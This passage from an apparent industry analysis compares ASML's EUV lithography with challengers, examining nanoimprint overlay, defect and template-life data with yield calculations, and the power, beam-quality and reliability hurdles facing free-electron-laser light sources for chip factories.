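A new scanner is useful only when the rest of the factory suits it. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, explains in Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022) that chipmakers also had to adjust masks, resists and chip-design software, using data from each to adjust the others. They needed one or two generations of chips to learn to use EUV fully. ASML also sells software that measures finished wafers and corrects the scanner's settings for each exposure, so a chipmaker that switched tools would have to replace that software too.

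Hosler describes another source of inertia, a rule called "copy exact". Chipmakers develop a process on the same type of tool they will use in production, then expand by buying more of them. A challenger's tool therefore has to be ready when a chipmaker starts developing a process, years before volume production. If it isn't, the challenger has to wait for the next generation.

Chipmakers' reluctance to change their existing process protects ASML better against some challengers than others. Nanoimprint needs new templates and resists, and X-ray lithography needs new masks and optics. A free-electron laser that emits at 13.5 nm could leave most of the existing process in place, although chipmakers would still need to test the laser with that process.

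### How long EUV took, and what happened to Mapper

Those who argue that challengers need decades usually cite ASML's own history. NTT researcher Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first EUV images in 1986 and remembers the audience as highly skeptical. ASML started its programme in 1997, shipped prototypes to research centres in Belgium and in Albany, New York, in 2006, and delivered a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010. The first product with an EUV-made chip, a Samsung phone, followed in 2019, although Benschop had once predicted volume production for 2006.

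EUV took 33 years to develop, including nine from the first machine at a chipmaker to a finished product. Canon delivered its nanoimprint machine to Toshiba Memory in 2017, so at the same pace it should reach volume production around 2026, but no customer has announced that it has. The prototype xLight plans for Albany in 2028 is closer to EUV's research machines of 2006, which came 13 years before the first product. The same interval would put the first product made with xLight's technology in 2041.

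The comparison is probably too harsh on xLight. EUV's developers had to invent the mirrors, masks, resists and light source together and make all of them work in a vacuum, while xLight wants to replace only the light source in a machine that already works. However, the light source was the main cause of EUV's delay, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power*. ASML also had help that few challengers can expect. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought stakes in ASML in 2012 and paid for some of its EUV research. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* also stresses government support and large amounts of long-term private investment.

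Accelerators can be built faster than this history implies. Hosler, who advocates FELs, points to the IR Demo, a laser at Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia that produced its first power within three years because it had a single purpose. Research facilities typically take 10 to 20 years to plan and build. But the IR Demo made infrared light, which needs a much less energetic electron beam than EUV does, and it did not have to supply light to a factory.

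Mapper Lithography ran out of money just as EUV, the technology it had hoped to beat, became usable. The Dutch company grew out of Delft University of Technology in 2000 and developed a machine that wrote patterns with thousands of parallel electron beams, without a mask. TSMC tested an early version. In 2018, Samsung and TSMC found the productivity of EUV scanners satisfactory. Mapper went bankrupt that December, and ASML bought its patents soon afterwards.

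Mapper is only one company, though, and its main difficulty, the slowness of electron beams, does not affect nanoimprint or FELs. ASML has also misjudged how long a lithography technology would last. Raaijmakers's *Young ASML had electrons on its roadmap* reports that in its early years the company expected optical lithography to last only another decade and sold electron-beam writers. An incumbent's forecast of which technology will last is therefore weak evidence by itself.

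Neither example says much about China, where the state can keep paying for a project long after private investors would have given up.

### Why ASML turned down free-electron lasers

ASML has not published a full account of why it stopped studying FELs, but the industry's doubts about EUV, which Hosler describes, probably played a large part. A large accelerator would also have solved only one of EUV's problems, leaving others such as defects. By the end of 2017 ASML was shipping 250 W plasma sources, so the original reason for the study no longer applied.

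Earlier free-electron-laser designs already included a separate accelerator that feeds many scanners, the feature Bits&Chips describes when it says that xLight's approach differs from the one ASML rejected. A clearer change is that chipmakers now rely on EUV, so an investment in its light source no longer depends on whether the technology will survive.

ASML has not changed its view. In December 2025 a spokesperson told van Gerven that the plasma source "remains the preferred current and future solution" on cost and performance. ASML makes the plasma source itself, so it has an obvious interest in saying so. The JPMorgan note of September 2026 reaches the same conclusion, though it is second-hand.

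### Terafab chooses ordinary scanners

Even an enthusiastic customer may be unwilling to rely on a new light source for a major factory. In June 2026 Elon Musk told ASML employees that Terafab, the chip factory his companies plan to build in Texas, would use ASML's EUV machines and could not exist without EUV, according to UDN's *馬斯克為Terafab搶EUV機台鋪路！「現身」ASML技術大會大談半導體計畫*. The article puts the initial investment at about $55 billion and the eventual total at up to $119 billion.

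In August Musk replied to a post on X with "FEL, FTW" (free-electron laser, for the win). TrendForce's *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab, Potentially Cutting Power* (2026) cited a report that Terafab might adopt such lasers. xLight's laser would feed ASML's scanners, so Terafab could use both.

Terafab has ordered conventional equipment. Its first EUV scanner, which has an ordinary plasma light source, is due in mid-2027, according to unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV chipmaking tool* (2026). Terafab plans to use Intel's 14A process, which Intel is developing on standard scanners. A different light source would require long testing and perhaps new masks and resists, which would delay the transfer of 14A to Terafab.

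The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) reports that Musk thanked ASML on 20 October for speeding up deliveries and gave late 2028 as a highly aspirational target for volume production. xLight plans to start up its prototype only in 2028, so it could not have equipped Terafab's first phase anyway. Terafab's choice of ASML is strong evidence that FELs will miss this generation of factories, but we can infer little from it about factories equipped in the late 2030s.

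### Delay, demand and cooperation

Supporters of the alternatives can also argue that delays don't necessarily mean failure, since EUV succeeded despite its own. Customers once held up ASML's old roadmaps at conferences to show how far the EUV light source had fallen behind schedule. ASML's newer plans have slipped too. In 2022 it expected High-NA scanners to enter volume production in 2025, and it now says 2027. If the 1,000 W source slips by as much, challengers will gain time.

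Demand for AI chips has also made alternatives easier to finance, but it pays for ASML's research too. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects the industry to be short of capacity for the foreseeable future, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says Elon Musk is 'very serious' about TeraFab chipmaking megaproject*. At the end of 2025 ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, more than a year's sales. In June 2026 xLight was seeking $350 million from investors, which 陳 says would bring its total funding to about $550 million. ASML spent roughly ten times that total, €4.7 billion, on research in 2025 alone.

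xLight's best opening may be the scanners that chipmakers already own. It claims that its laser could raise the productivity of existing American factories by 50%, about the same gain that ASML expects from its 1,000 W source. ASML could not confirm to heise online that it would be able to fit that source to older machines. If it cannot, a chipmaker with many older scanners would have a reason to consider xLight, provided that ASML agreed to adapt them.

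ASML's cooperation with xLight makes such an agreement more plausible. It also protects ASML, which can follow the prototype's development at little cost and keep its own light source if the laser fails. If the laser works, ASML could buy the technology, as it bought the plasma source by acquiring Cymer.

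## Whether nanoimprint can align layers and avoid defects well enough

Supporters and critics of nanoimprint agree that it can print very fine lines but disagree about whether it can align layers accurately enough and keep defects low enough. The machine presses a template onto each wafer about 100 times, and every press must line up with the layer below. Processors, DRAM and flash memory differ widely in how much misalignment and how many defects they can tolerate.

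| | Advanced processors | DRAM | Flash memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay error | about 1 nm | 2.1 to 2.8 nm | under 5 nm |
| Defects per cm² | under 0.01 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |

Sreenivasan (2017) gives the defect limits and the 5 nm overlay limit for flash. That overlay limit probably still holds, because flash makers have since relied more on stacked cells (3D NAND) than on finer lines. *Nanoimprint lithography performance advances for new application spaces* (Ifuku, Yonekawa and colleagues, 2024) allows DRAM an overlay error of 15 to 20% of the half-pitch, which gives the range in the table for a half-pitch of 14 nm. The figure for processors is rougher. Koch and Patel, analysts at SemiAnalysis, say that Canon's overlay, specified at under 4 nm, is about four times too large for advanced chips.

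### What Canon and its customers have measured

In the next table, the 2026 figures come from Resnick and the 2025 figures from Koch and Patel. *A review of nanoimprint lithography for high-volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Resnick and Choi, 2017) is the source for the older results on overlay and template life, and Sreenivasan is the source for the rest.

| Measure | Result | Date | Conditions |
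|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay, both layers imprinted on one machine | 2.1 and 1.8 nm in the two directions | 2017 | Older model, test template, full fields only, linear errors removed |
| Overlay on a DUV scanner's layer | 4.0 nm | 2017 | Test template, three wafers, full and partial fields |
| Overlay on a DUV scanner's layer | 2.4 and 2.2 nm on average, 2.2 and 2.1 nm on the best wafer | 2026 | Full and partial fields, 96 points per field |
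| Defects | about 1.1 per cm² | 2017 | At 80 wafers an hour |
| Random defects | at most 0.03 per cm² | 2026 | Test template, half-pitch of 20 to 29 nm, 32 measurements in five months |
| Particles added by the machine | one per 1,250 wafers | 2017 | Canon's machine |
| Particles added by the machine | one per 2,500 wafers | 2026 | Several imprint stations |
| Template life | 325 wafers | 2017 | At 1.1 defects per cm² |
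| Template life | 80 lots, or about 2,000 wafers | 2026 | Until the template gains 0.1 defects per cm² |
| Template life | about 50 wafers | 2025 | Customers' trials |
| Throughput | 80 wafers an hour | 2017 | Four stations |
| Throughput | 100 wafers an hour | 2025 | Four stations, maximum rating |
| Electrical yield | over 90% for lines 10 m long | 2012 | One layer, half-pitch of 26 nm, with Toshiba |

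Most of these results come from Canon and its partners, and many come from test patterns instead of real chips. The main exception is the template life of 50 wafers, which is also by far the worst figure for that measure.

### Aligning to a layer that a scanner printed

The same-machine figure makes nanoimprint look better than it is at aligning with layers printed by a scanner. An overlay error is the difference between the position errors of two layers. If one machine prints both layers, any consistent distortion appears in both and cancels out. A scanner's lenses and stages distort a layer differently, so the distortions don't cancel when a template has to align with that layer. *Overlay control for nanoimprint lithography* (Fukuhara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats matching imprint to imprint and matching imprint to optical tools as separate problems.

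The same-machine test was also easier because Canon left out the partial fields at the wafer's edge and subtracted simple errors of scale and rotation before calculating the result. Huxiu's *绕开DUV的中国答卷* (2026) credits the current FPA-1200NZ2C with a same-machine overlay of 1.8 nm. In Resnick and Choi's review, 1.8 nm is the result for an earlier model, in one direction only.

Chipmakers would use nanoimprint for a few layers and scanners for the rest, so the relevant alignment error is between a nanoimprinted layer and one made by a scanner. This error has fallen from 4.0 nm to about 2.4 nm in nine years. By Ifuku and colleagues' rule, 2.4 nm is good enough for DRAM layers with a half-pitch down to somewhere between 12 and 16 nm. It is still more than twice the limit for processors.

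Some errors are much larger than these averages suggest. On the best wafer in the 2026 test, the standard deviation was about 0.7 nm, yet at least one point was 6.3 nm out of place. If the errors followed a bell curve, the worst of several thousand points would be off by only about 3 nm. Unless the 6.3 nm reading was a measurement error, a few places on the wafer are aligned far worse than the rest.

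Alignment is difficult partly because the machine's microscopes measure only eight errors, two at each corner of the field, and a field can line up at all four corners and still bend in between. Canon maps these bends beforehand on test wafers and corrects them by heating parts of the field. In Resnick and Choi's tests, this left errors of less than 1.3 nm. The method works for bends that repeat from field to field or wafer to wafer, but the machine cannot detect new bends while it prints.

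An ASML scanner has two wafer stages, so it can measure one wafer while it exposes another. Koch and Patel say it reads ten times as many alignment marks as Canon's machine, spread over the whole wafer. They think Canon can fix its overlay, but perhaps only with major changes to the machine. They also think Canon's alignment marks are too large and waste wafer area that could hold chips. Kioxia's *Technology Topics* describes a special design rule for the marks and another for patterns on uneven surfaces.

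Contact between the template and the wafer also causes distortions. Tatsuhiko Higashiki, who led lithography development at Toshiba, writes in SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography and nanodefect management for semiconductor fabrication* that the thickness of the resist film deforms the template and shifts the pattern near the wafer's edge. The rectangular template also hangs over the edge of the round wafer, where Canon's engineers say contact tends to become unstable. About a third of all fields are partial fields, which extend past the edge. According to Sreenivasan, they hold more than 10% of the working chips, so a factory cannot simply skip them.

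Errors in the template also reach the wafer at full size. The three template copies that Resnick describes each had errors of up to about 1.2 nm, more than ASML's entire overlay error. But the errors were nearly the same on all three copies, so Canon can measure them once and correct most of them by heating.

In SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography hopes to make an impact*, Canon's Byung Jin Choi says overlay is more challenging than resolution and that the company is aiming for overlay well below 2 nm. Reaching that target would satisfy DRAM makers for another generation or so.

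### Particles and the life of a template

A single hard particle thicker than the residual layer can leave a lasting flaw in the template. A scanner's mask is less vulnerable because it never touches the wafer and can have a pellicle to protect it.

Resnick and Choi calculate that a nanoimprint machine must keep hard particles to no more than about one per 1,000 wafers. They want a template to last that many wafers, and assume that every hard particle leaves a flaw and that particles may add no more than 0.1 flaws per cm². A field covers 8.6 cm², so this limit allows less than one flaw per template.

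Canon has met that target by reducing particle contamination in several ways. Even ceramic parts shed particles, but heat treatment cut the rate to 0.3% of its original level. A curtain of clean air keeps most of the remaining particles away from the template and wafer. The template also becomes electrically charged when it is pulled off the resist, which attracts dust, so Canon tested a nearby plate at a higher voltage that attracts the dust instead. However, the smallest particles Canon counted in the air-curtain tests were 80 nm across, and particles a third of that size could still be thicker than the residual layer.

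Canon's 2026 figures are consistent with each other, since a machine that adds one particle per 2,500 wafers could plausibly use the same template for 2,000 wafers. But Koch and Patel say templates last about 50 wafers for the customers trying out the machine.

Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Sreenivasan's cost model for memory allows up to five repeating flaws per cm², or about 43 in a field, before the factory replaces a template, while the limit for Resnick's figure is less than one. A customer making real chips may also stop using a template much earlier than a test engineer would, for example at the first flaw in a critical place.

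Canon's particle counts also include only the particles that the machine adds, but wafers already have particles on them when they arrive. Resnick and Choi traced 61% of all defects to the layer already on the wafer in a run of 25 wafers that Canon had prepared at one site and shipped overseas for imprinting. A template in a chip factory imprints wafers that have been through hundreds of earlier steps, so it could wear out much sooner than one in Canon's laboratory, even if both use the same machine.

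The two sides also disagree about what causes the damage. Sreenivasan attributes repeating flaws almost entirely to particles, in which case cleaner machines and wafers would solve the problem. Koch and Patel say that features on the template tend to break off under repeated stamping, that each break leaves both a flaw and a loose particle, and that there is no clear solution. Neither side has published a long run on product wafers to settle the question, but Canon's engineers still name longer template life as one of their next goals.

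Template life also determines whether a factory can inspect every template. At 25 wafers an hour per station, a template that lasts 50 wafers is used up in two hours, and Koch and Patel say an inspection takes about as long. A four-station machine would then need four inspection tools. If templates last 2,000 wafers, each one runs for about 80 hours and inspecting them all becomes affordable. Otherwise, factories would have to inspect the master thoroughly but only a sample of the copies, and accept that some flawed copies will reach production.

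Templates also need stricter inspection than a scanner's masks. A 20 nm flaw on a mask would shrink to about 5 nm on the wafer and might not print, whereas a template would print it at 20 nm.

### Trapped bubbles and broken lines

Some defects appear in one field and not the next. The resist has to fill every recess in the template before it hardens, and any bubble that remains becomes a hole in the pattern. Small bubbles dissolve in the resist if they have time, so faster filling can leave more defects. Resnick and Choi found that the number of unfilled features stayed the same as they shortened the filling time, then began to rise at 1.0 second. Canon's target of 80 wafers an hour requires a filling time of 1.1 seconds, which leaves little margin.

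Large features, such as the alignment marks between chips, fill with resist last, which can leave holes, so Canon divided them into narrow strips that fill faster. Other holes come from organic vapours in the air, which settle on the wafer and leave spots that the resist flows around. Higashiki also describes molecules rearranging along the walls of the recesses, where the resist stagnates and its viscosity changes. This matters more as recesses get narrower, because a larger share of the liquid is close to a wall.

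In 2026, Resnick named unfilled features and collapsed lines as the main sources of random defects. The highest density his team measured, 0.03 defects per cm², was still less than a thirtieth of the 2017 figure. The tests were not identical, but their differences are unlikely to fully explain such a large improvement.

Electrical tests show which flaws break a circuit, while inspection only counts the flaws a tool can detect. Published electrical results are scarce. In 2017 Sreenivasan knew of only one set, from work with Toshiba, in which more than 90% of lines 10 m long conducted properly. Each line and the gap beside it cover only 0.0052 cm², so a 10% failure rate corresponds to about 20 fatal flaws per cm². The result dates from 2012, and defect levels have fallen since. Chipmakers would now learn more from a new electrical test than from another inspection count.

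### What defects do to yield

Small defect densities add up quickly over many layers. If each of n imprinted layers has D fatal flaws per square centimetre, the simple yield formula for a chip of area A becomes:

Y = e^(−A × D × n)

A large AI processor has an area of about 8 cm². With 20 imprinted layers and 0.01 defects per cm² in each layer, it would have an average of 8 × 0.01 × 20 = 1.6 defects. If defects occur at random, about 20% of the processors (e^(−1.6)) would have none.

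| Chip area | Imprinted layers | Yield at D = 0.01 | Yield at D = 0.03 | Yield at D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm² | 20 | 20% | 0.8% | about 1 in 9 million |
| 8 cm² | 2 | 85% | 62% | 20% |
| 1 cm² | 20 | 82% | 55% | 14% |
| 1 cm² | 2 | 98% | 94% | 82% |

The middle column uses the highest random defect level in Canon's 2026 tests. At that level, almost no large processors with 20 imprinted layers would work, while a chipmaker would lose only 6% of small chips with two. Even at Sreenivasan's limit for processors, 0.01, it would lose four out of five large chips with 20 imprinted layers.

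The formula underestimates yield in that many of the visible flaws it counts are harmless, but overestimates it by leaving out losses from all the other steps in the factory. It also assumes that flaws are random, whereas a damaged template repeats the same flaw each time it prints. An 8 cm² processor nearly fills the field, so one fatal flaw on a template ruins every processor it prints until somebody notices. If the field holds eight 1 cm² chips, the same flaw ruins one in eight.

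Such accidents become more frequent with more imprinted layers, because each layer needs its own template. At one damaging particle per 2,500 wafers, a process with 20 imprinted layers would damage one of its templates about every 125 wafers, compared with about every 1,250 wafers for a process with two.

### Why memory can live with more flaws

Most of a memory chip is a grid of identical cells, and designers add spare rows and columns to it. The manufacturer tests every chip after production and permanently redirects the addresses of faulty rows or columns to the spares. A chip with a few bad cells can then be sold as fully working.

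In the table's example of a 1 cm² chip with 20 layers and 0.1 defects per cm² per layer, each chip has two fatal flaws on average, and only 14% of chips have none. If the spares can repair up to six flaws, more than 99% of the chips work. But a flaw in the control circuits around the grid can still ruin the chip, and one large flaw may disable more rows than there are spares.

Switching off faulty cores rescues only some damaged processors, because much of a processor's wiring has no duplicate.

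### Which layers nanoimprint could take

Koch and Patel give considerable weight to customers' behavior. Kioxia and Micron would both gain from a cheaper alternative to EUV, yet at SPIE conferences over two years they repeatedly complained about defects and the cost and life of templates. They also suggested that rough template edges make the side-wall method necessary for features below 20 nm. Kioxia has printed lines with a half-pitch of 14 nm in a single imprint, so 20 nm is not an absolute limit, although lines can be rougher in a demonstration than in a product.

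Supporters reply that nanoimprint can start with memory chips and pattern only a few layers, leaving the rest to scanners. By Canon's figures, random defects would not be an obstacle in memory, because 0.03 per cm² is far below the limit for both flash and DRAM. Template life would still be a problem, because memory makers also have to buy and inspect new templates.

Using nanoimprint for only a few layers greatly improves yield, as the table shows. But each imprinted layer must then align to a layer printed by a scanner, the kind of alignment nanoimprint does worst. The scanner that prints the next layer must also align to the imprinted one.

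3D NAND is the best fit for nanoimprint. Canon's overlay error is about half of what 3D NAND permits, random defects are rare enough, and spare cells compensate for many of those that remain. If templates last for about 2,000 product wafers, flash makers have no obvious technical reason to reject the machine for layers with a half-pitch of around 20 nm, but if they last for only 50, nanoimprint is doubtful even for flash.

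In DRAM, the plausible candidates for nanoimprint are layers with a half-pitch of roughly 16 to 20 nm, which are too fine for one DUV exposure. Canon's average overlay error is small enough for those layers, at least on test wafers. At 14 nm, it meets the looser end of the range of requirements given by Ifuku and colleagues but not the strict end, so the finest layers would need better alignment.

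For processors, Tom's Hardware suggests contact layers, some steps in multiple patterning and other less critical layers. Contacts are a doubtful choice, because the smallest ones have to meet both a transistor and a wire only nanometres wide. *Nanoimprint lithography performance and applications* (Yamakawa, Ifuku and colleagues, 2024) proposes wiring levels and the cuts that divide long lines. These are more realistic where the wires are fairly wide, but DUV scanners already print many such layers. With two imprinted layers and Canon's highest defect level, more than a third of large AI processors would still be lost if every defect ruined a chip. Canon would have to reduce defects at least another threefold before a processor maker with access to EUV had much reason to try nanoimprint.

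The requirements are looser outside mainstream chips. Bits&Chips lists less advanced processors and memory, sensors, tiny mechanical devices and metalenses (flat lenses with a nanoscale pattern) as examples. According to Huxiu, photonic chips, sensors and the optical parts of augmented-reality displays usually need fewer than ten layers, and some need only three or four. Nanoimprint may already be accurate enough for many of these products, but hardly any of them need EUV.

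## Whether an accelerator can light a chip factory reliably

A chip factory runs its scanners day and night, so a shared light source has to be dependable as well as bright. No accelerator has yet delivered even one kilowatt of EUV light. Several have achieved parts of what a free-electron laser (FEL) for lithography would need, but at longer wavelengths, lower energies or smaller currents.

### The closest machines so far

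The best precedent for power is the successor to Jefferson Laboratory's IR Demo, another infrared FEL. In 2006 it produced 14.3 kW of light while recovering energy from its electron beam. In *Design of High-Power Free-Electron Lasers for EUV Lithography Applications*, Hajima proposes a similar machine for EUV.

KEK's test accelerator, the compact ERL, sends electrons round a loop about 90 m long. In 2020 and 2021, researchers there used it to amplify infrared light, at a wavelength that *Construction and Commissioning of Infrared SASE-FEL at cERL* (Honda, 2022) gives as 20 micrometres. But they fired the beam in short bursts and did not recover its energy. In early 2022 they ran a continuous beam of about 0.25 milliamperes (mA) and recovered nearly all its energy, but without lasing. The EUV design needs 10 mA, 40 times as much. *Field emission at KEK-cERL* (Umemori, 2025) lists a continuous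 current of 1 mA in November 2023, a tenth of what the design needs.

| Machine | Beam energy | Current | Beam power | Laser light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson Laboratory FEL, 2006 | 115 MeV | 8.5 mA | 1 MW | 14.3 kW at 1,600 nm |
| Jefferson Laboratory energy-recovery test, 2003 | 1,055 MeV | 0.08 mA | 0.08 MW | none |
| KEK test accelerator, 2023 | 17.5 MeV | 1 mA | 0.02 MW | none reported at this current |
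| KEK's EUV design | 800 MeV | 10 mA | 8 MW | 17.8 kW at 13.5 nm, simulated |

The design calls for more than 400 times the beam power of KEK's test machine. No continuous energy-recovery machine has exceeded about 2 MW, according to *R&D toward next generation Energy Recovery Linacs* (Fomin, Abukeshek and colleagues, 2026).

KEK has also reached about 1 mA only with small bunches. *Stable beam operation of approximately 1 mA beam* (Sakai, Arakawa and colleagues, 2024) describes three runs at about 0.9 mA. One delivered as many bunches per second as the EUV design, but each bunch held only an eleventh of the charge. Dense bunches are harder to handle because their electrons repel each other. Tanikawa, Sagehashi and colleagues (2023) reported energy recovery with highly charged bunches, though the beam still lost some electrons. *Recent studies on high current operation at the compact ERL*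 (Kurata, Sagehashi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at energy recovery with full-size bunches while the undulators amplified light. The infrared laser has not reached full strength because its undulators are too short. Tanikawa (2025) says KEK is building a regenerative amplifier, which feeds some of the light back for another pass.

### Why 13.5 nm is harder than infrared

An FEL works well only if the electron beam is about as narrow and parallel as the light it amplifies. Accelerator physicists measure this with the normalised emittance ε, which combines the beam's width with its spread of directions. Hajima gives the condition as:

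ε ≤ γλ / (4π)

The emittance limit is about 29 mm·mrad for Jefferson Laboratory's infrared laser. For 13.5 nm light from an 800 MeV beam, it is 1.7 mm·mrad, which is 17 times stricter. In Hajima's simulation of an earlier EUV design, increasing the emittance from 0.8 to 2 mm·mrad reduced the power from 12 kW to 4.2 kW.

KEK's current design assumes beam emittances of 2.0 and 0.9 mm·mrad in the two directions. Sakai and colleagues measured 2.1 and 1.1 with the larger of their two bunch sizes. That is encouraging, but the design needs nearly the same beam quality with eleven times the charge. The design would also accelerate the electrons to 11 MeV instead of 3 before they enter the main accelerator, and electrons disturb each other less at higher energy.

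The infrared laser was also more efficient, turning about 1.5% of the beam's power into light, compared with 0.23% in KEK's EUV simulation. Each watt of EUV therefore takes more than six times as much beam power as a watt of infrared.

The main limit on Jefferson Laboratory's laser was heat, which warped the two mirrors it bounced light between. The group reached 14.3 kW only after cooling sapphire mirrors with liquid nitrogen. Distortion matters more at shorter wavelengths, and mirror heating held the laboratory's ultraviolet laser to 150 W, according to Adolphsen and colleagues. KEK's design avoids this problem inside the laser because the light builds up in a single pass without mirrors, but it still needs mirrors to carry the light to the scanners.

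Other machines have demonstrated some of the remaining capabilities. The 2003 test recovered energy from a beam of more than 1 GeV, and an electron gun at Cornell University has supplied 65 mA. Adolphsen and colleagues write that accelerators usually advance in steps of about a factor of ten, and that larger steps risk failure because several extensions of existing technology can go wrong together. The step from Jefferson Laboratory's 1 MW beam to KEK's 8 MW is within that range. But an EUV machine would also need much better beam quality, which makes the step riskier than the increase in power alone would.

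Jefferson Laboratory also saw an instability called beam breakup, in which fields left behind by earlier bunches push later ones off course. It appeared at a few milliamperes. KEK designed its cavities to prevent beam breakup until the current exceeds 600 mA, but has not yet run them above 1 mA.

### Hardware work in 2025 and 2026

A Japanese government programme has funded KEK's FEL work since April 2025, according to KEK (2026). In *The Vast Light Source*, Honda (2026) describes a five-year project to develop efficient acceleration, high current, lasing and the overall design. Michizono explains in *Overview of accelerator element development in KEK for realization of EUV-FEL* that KEK would build an EUV prototype only after about five years of component development. That schedule points to a prototype in the 2030s.

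The superconducting cavity is one component that needs work. Strong fields can pull electrons out of a cavity's walls, which wastes cooling power and produces radiation. This effect, called field emission, forced KEK to lower its test beam from a planned 35 MeV to 20 MeV. KEK's cavities now run at about 8 million volts per metre, while the EUV design requires 12.5 to 15 million in each of 64 cavities. Umemori attributes part of the problem to assembly mistakes the team made when it lacked experience, so newer cavities may do better.

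The PERLE accelerator in France is meant to recover energy from a 20 mA, 250 MeV electron beam, which carries 5 MW of power. Its gun produced its first electrons in May 2026. PERLE could show whether energy recovery works at several megawatts, though it will not be an EUV laser.

xLight said in January 2026 that it was building prototypes and first production units of its main components, including cavities, undulators and an electron source, according to Kelez's slides. It does not appear to have published measurements of a beam. The Chinese designs for EUV accelerators also still rest on theory and simulation.

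### When one failure stops every scanner

Suppose a factory has ten scanners, and each light source works 95% of the time. With ten separate sources, the factory loses 5% of its possible exposures, but the failures are spread out, so at least eight scanners have light about 99% of the time. One shared source with the same uptime loses the same share of exposures, but it stops all ten scanners at once, for a total of 438 hours a year, and every wafer that needs an EUV layer has to wait.

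A second accelerator would cut the time that the ten scanners are without light from 5% to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), provided that either accelerator can supply all ten and that their failures are independent.

| Arrangement | Average output | Time with all ten scanners dark |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate sources | 95% | almost never |
| One shared source | 95% | 438 hours a year |
| Two shared sources | 99.75% | 22 hours a year |
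| Two shared sources, with common parts down 1% of the time | 98.75% | 109 hours a year |

This is the strongest argument for xLight's plan to put two lasers at each site. One plasma source cannot take over when another fails, so a pair of accelerators could give the factory more working hours than ten plasma sources with the same individual uptime. However, the last row shows that this advantage depends heavily on the parts the two accelerators share. A failure in a shared power supply, refrigeration plant or set of mirrors can stop both, and even 1% downtime in such parts would cause most of the remaining stoppages.

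The spare accelerator also has to take over quickly. If it is switched off to save electricity, the scanners sit idle while operators bring up its beam. The switchover can be faster if both accelerators run at part load, but the factory then has to power and cool two machines.

Short stops matter too, because a ten-minute stop every day would interrupt all ten scanners 365 times a year, even though it would take up only 0.7% of the time. Some stops are deliberate, to protect people and equipment. At KEK, 16 monitors detect stray electrons and can shut off the beam within 10 microseconds. A factory's accelerator would need a similar system, and each false alarm could cut off the light to all the scanners.

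Existing machines offer little evidence about uptime. In June 2018, KEK's accelerator ran at 0.8 to 0.9 mA for three hours, which Myajima calls very stable in *cERL*. It operated for a total of 27 weeks between October 2019 and November 2023, in campaigns of three to six weeks each. Research groups run their machines when they have experiments and money, so the gaps between campaigns don't mean the accelerator was broken, but KEK has never tried to run it like factory equipment.

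Its cavities also lost performance in use. KEK restored them with short bursts of extra power, which took 40 minutes for one cavity and eight hours for another. A factory with a spare accelerator could schedule this treatment without stopping its scanners, but it would have no backup during the treatment.

### Splitting the beam with mirrors

The light leaves an FEL as a thin, intense beam, which could damage the first mirror it strikes. Three metres from the end of KEK's laser, each pulse would deliver about 10 millijoules per square centimetre. In experiments with other lasers, silicon and EUV mirror coatings began to erode at about 20, only twice as much.

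Nakamura and colleagues propose to spread the beam out first. A curved mirror, set at a shallow angle of about 2° to the beam, would stretch the beam until it is about 100 mm tall. A second mirror, made of several curved segments, would widen the beam and split it into one beam per scanner. By then each pulse would be 10,000 times weaker than the level that erodes a mirror. Two more shallow-angle mirrors would focus each beam for its scanner.

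The researchers expect this arrangement to avoid damage and loss of light, but even good mirrors absorb some. If each of the four mirrors reflects 95%, about 81% of the light arrives, and KEK's simulated source would still give each of ten scanners 1.45 kW. If each mirror reflects 90%, each scanner would get 1.17 kW.

Steady heat may be a harder problem than single pulses. At 162.5 million pulses a second, 10 millijoules per square centimetre per pulse adds up to 1.6 MW per square centimetre. Tilting the mirror to 2° from the beam spreads this over an area 29 times as large, but a mirror that absorbed 5% would still have to shed nearly 3 kW from each square centimetre. Moving the mirror farther from the laser would help, because the beam widens as it travels, but would require a longer tunnel. KEK's comparison with the erosion threshold does not show whether a mirror could withstand this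 steady heat, and nobody has tested such a mirror system with kilowatts of EUV. Honda says work on the light's path to the scanner has to proceed alongside work on the accelerator.

xLight would divide the electrons as well as the light. Kelez's slides show several independent FEL lines fed by one accelerator. A fault in one undulator would then stop only the scanners on that line, and each line's first mirror would receive less power. The accelerator itself would remain common to all of them.

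### Heat, speckle and resist inside the scanner

Each mirror in a scanner absorbs about 30% of the light that hits it, so the first mirror would absorb about 600 W from a 2 kW beam, compared with 150 W from a 500 W source. The mirrors and mask expand as they warm, which can shift or blur the pattern.

Kelez claims that an FEL would heat the optics less. This is plausible because nearly all of an FEL's light falls within the range of wavelengths the mirrors reflect well, while a tin plasma emits over almost twice that range. But the plasma source's collector is also a mirror and already removes much of the unwanted light, so the benefit to the mirrors after it may be small. ASML will also have to manage more heat if it sells 1,000 W plasma sources, so heating is more a problem with very bright sources in general than with FELs in particular. Neither KEK nor xLight appears to have tested a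 scanner's optics at these powers.

Speckle, a grainy pattern of bright spots, is a problem more specific to lasers. Adding pulses does not remove it if every pulse takes the same path through the same optics, because the bright spots fall in the same places each time. The delays inside the illuminator reduce it because the delayed parts of the beam add like light from separate lamps. The graininess falls roughly with the square root of the number of parts, so 100 equal, independent parts would leave 10% of it and 10,000 would leave 1%. The scanning motion should smooth it further. Even so, small variations in dose change the width of a fine line, so xLight's calculation still needs to be tested on wafers.

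The resist may also respond differently to FEL light. In KEK's design, 1 kW at a scanner would arrive in pulses of about 6 microjoules. At the pulse rate implied by Nguyen's earlier slides, xLight's 2 kW would arrive in pulses of about 1 millijoule, compared with about 10 millijoules from ASML's plasma. KEK's pulses would still be very intense because they last only about 100 femtoseconds. The agenda of EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop* (2026) lists a June 2026 talk by an xLight researcher on how FEL exposure affects a resist's sensitivity and chemistry. Chipmakers would want results for their own resists.

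### Shielding and floor space

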